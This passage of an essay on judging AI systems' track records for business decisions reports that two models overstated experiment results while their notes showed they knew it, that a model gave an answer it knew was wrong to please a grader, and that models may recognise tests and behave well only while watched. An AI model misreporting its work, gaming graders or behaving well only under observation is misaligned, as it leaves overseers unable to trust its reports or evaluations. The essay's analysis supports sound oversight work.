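Another approach is to give an AI a problem that people have already solved but whose solution it hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems and compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

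In their summary of the test, Owen and Bye (2026) report that each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. It had to think of an idea, run experiments and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%. Most of what worked seemed to come from existing methods.

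Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by luck, and their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

Epoch AI caught this because it had a measured human result and experts to check the work. A board reading a model's account of how well the model's strategy worked would have neither. Whoever keeps an AI's track record should therefore set the scoring rule beforehand, count every attempt and not rely on the AI's own account.

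The test covered a single invention, and newer models may do better. The human method was probably in the training data of two models released before Epoch AI finished its write-up, but neither fully matched it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

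Companies could build similar tests from their own archives. A retailer might give a model the confidential files from 200 past decisions about new stores, each as it stood on the day of the decision. The model couldn't have read about the stores' profits, though it would know about the pandemic and anything else that made the news.

### Good behaviour under observation

A long and honest record of good decisions may still fail to predict what an AI system will do once it has real power. A system with aims its owner would reject has a reason to decide well while people are watching, because that gets it more authority. The same is true of ambitious employees, but their ambitions are familiar, and a thousand companies with a thousand different managers would not all be betrayed in the same way, as they could be if they all relied on the same AI system.

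Bayes' rule shows why more good decisions may not help:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if it has other aims ÷ chance of the record if it doesn't)

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI has aims other than the owner's. If such an AI would reveal those aims in 1% of the decisions people watch, 300 watched decisions with no sign of them lower the 5% to about 0.3%. If it would never reveal them while watched, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the AI has other aims, so the estimate stays at 5% even after a million decisions.

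How far this worry applies depends partly on whether an AI can tell when people are testing it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model considered in 96% of runs of one test that it might be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive AI, warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests may appear harmless in a test and behave differently afterwards.

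A model can notice that a situation looks artificial, consider that it might be a test, and still behave as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has not shown how much of it Mythos 5.2 has. In 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's choices better or worse.

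Models that adjust their answers to a grader do not always seem to have bad motives, but the motive hardly matters for a track record, because a model that gives the expected answer can earn a high score without showing its own judgment. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training exercise in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it. The model sometimes gave the answer it expected to score well, with an elaborate justification that N8 Programs thinks was well meant.

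The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged use, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. An owner could raise an AI's spending limit gradually and withdraw its authority after a bad decision. This limits the damage from an incompetent system but works less well against one that behaves well only until it has more authority. Such a system has little to gain from misbehaving in the early stages, and by the last stage its owner can no longer easily stop it.

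### A trial with veterinary practices

The most practical place to test an AI's judgment about acquisitions is probably a company that makes a lot of small ones. Suppose a group buys 160 local veterinary practices a year and always has more candidates than money. It could run a trial like this:

1. Staff shortlist practices in pairs, with the money to buy one from each pair.
2. The acquisition team and an AI read the same file. Each records its choice and the profit it expects from both practices, without seeing what the other wrote.
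3. If they agree, the group buys that practice. If they disagree, a random draw settles whose choice it follows.
4. Two years later, an outside accountant checks whether the practice has reached a profit target that the group set before the purchase.

If the AI and the team disagree about one pair in five, the group would need 470 pairs to detect the difference in the earlier example. Buying would take about three years, and the last results would arrive after five. The group would have to use one version of the model throughout, which is easiest with a model it can download and keep.

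Correlated errors could greatly lengthen the trial. With a correlation of 0.01 within each group of disputed purchases, the company would need about 880 pairs. At 0.05 the trial could never succeed, because each group would give no more information than 20 independent purchases, and the test needs 47. Four companies could pool their results and buy 880 practices within a year and a half, but purchases made so close together are more likely to share good or bad luck. Competitors may also be reluctant to share their results. Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies would not supply the missing data, because it would keep participants' records from the public.

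A positive result would justify letting the AI choose between similar practices. It would not show that the AI could tell the group whether to keep buying practices at all, or whether to merge with its largest rival.

### Whether organisations will wait

Five years is a long time to wait before using an AI system that its developer replaces every few months, and organisations have never held people to this standard. A chief executive who makes one large acquisition a year for seven years has only seven results to judge. If 1,000 people with no skill did the same and each deal had an even chance of success, about 62 of them would get at least six right and look like excellent candidates for a bigger job.

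Boards choose executives partly on records like these and partly on interviews, references and reputation. Consulting firms advertise their past clients and well-qualified staff but rarely publish how often their advice worked. Credentials are a poor substitute for that record. Harford recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Tetlock began his research because highly credentialed experts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so at least some of them had to be badly wrong.

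A company that accepts a consultant on reputation will probably accept an AI the same way. It may look at a forecasting leaderboard, ask what competitors use and try the system on a few old cases. That would fit how the owners of Barton and colleagues' 3,505 trading accounts behaved. Some organisations will be more careful. Epoch AI held models to the standard it sets for employees, but it studies AI for a living and could finish the test in weeks.

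AI should arguably be held to a stricter standard than people. A board that hires a poor chief executive harms one company, and other boards can learn from its mistake. If thousands of companies hand their decisions to the same model, its mistakes reach all of them before anyone has results to learn from. But most of that extra harm falls on other companies and the public, so a single board has little reason to delay delegating for their sake.
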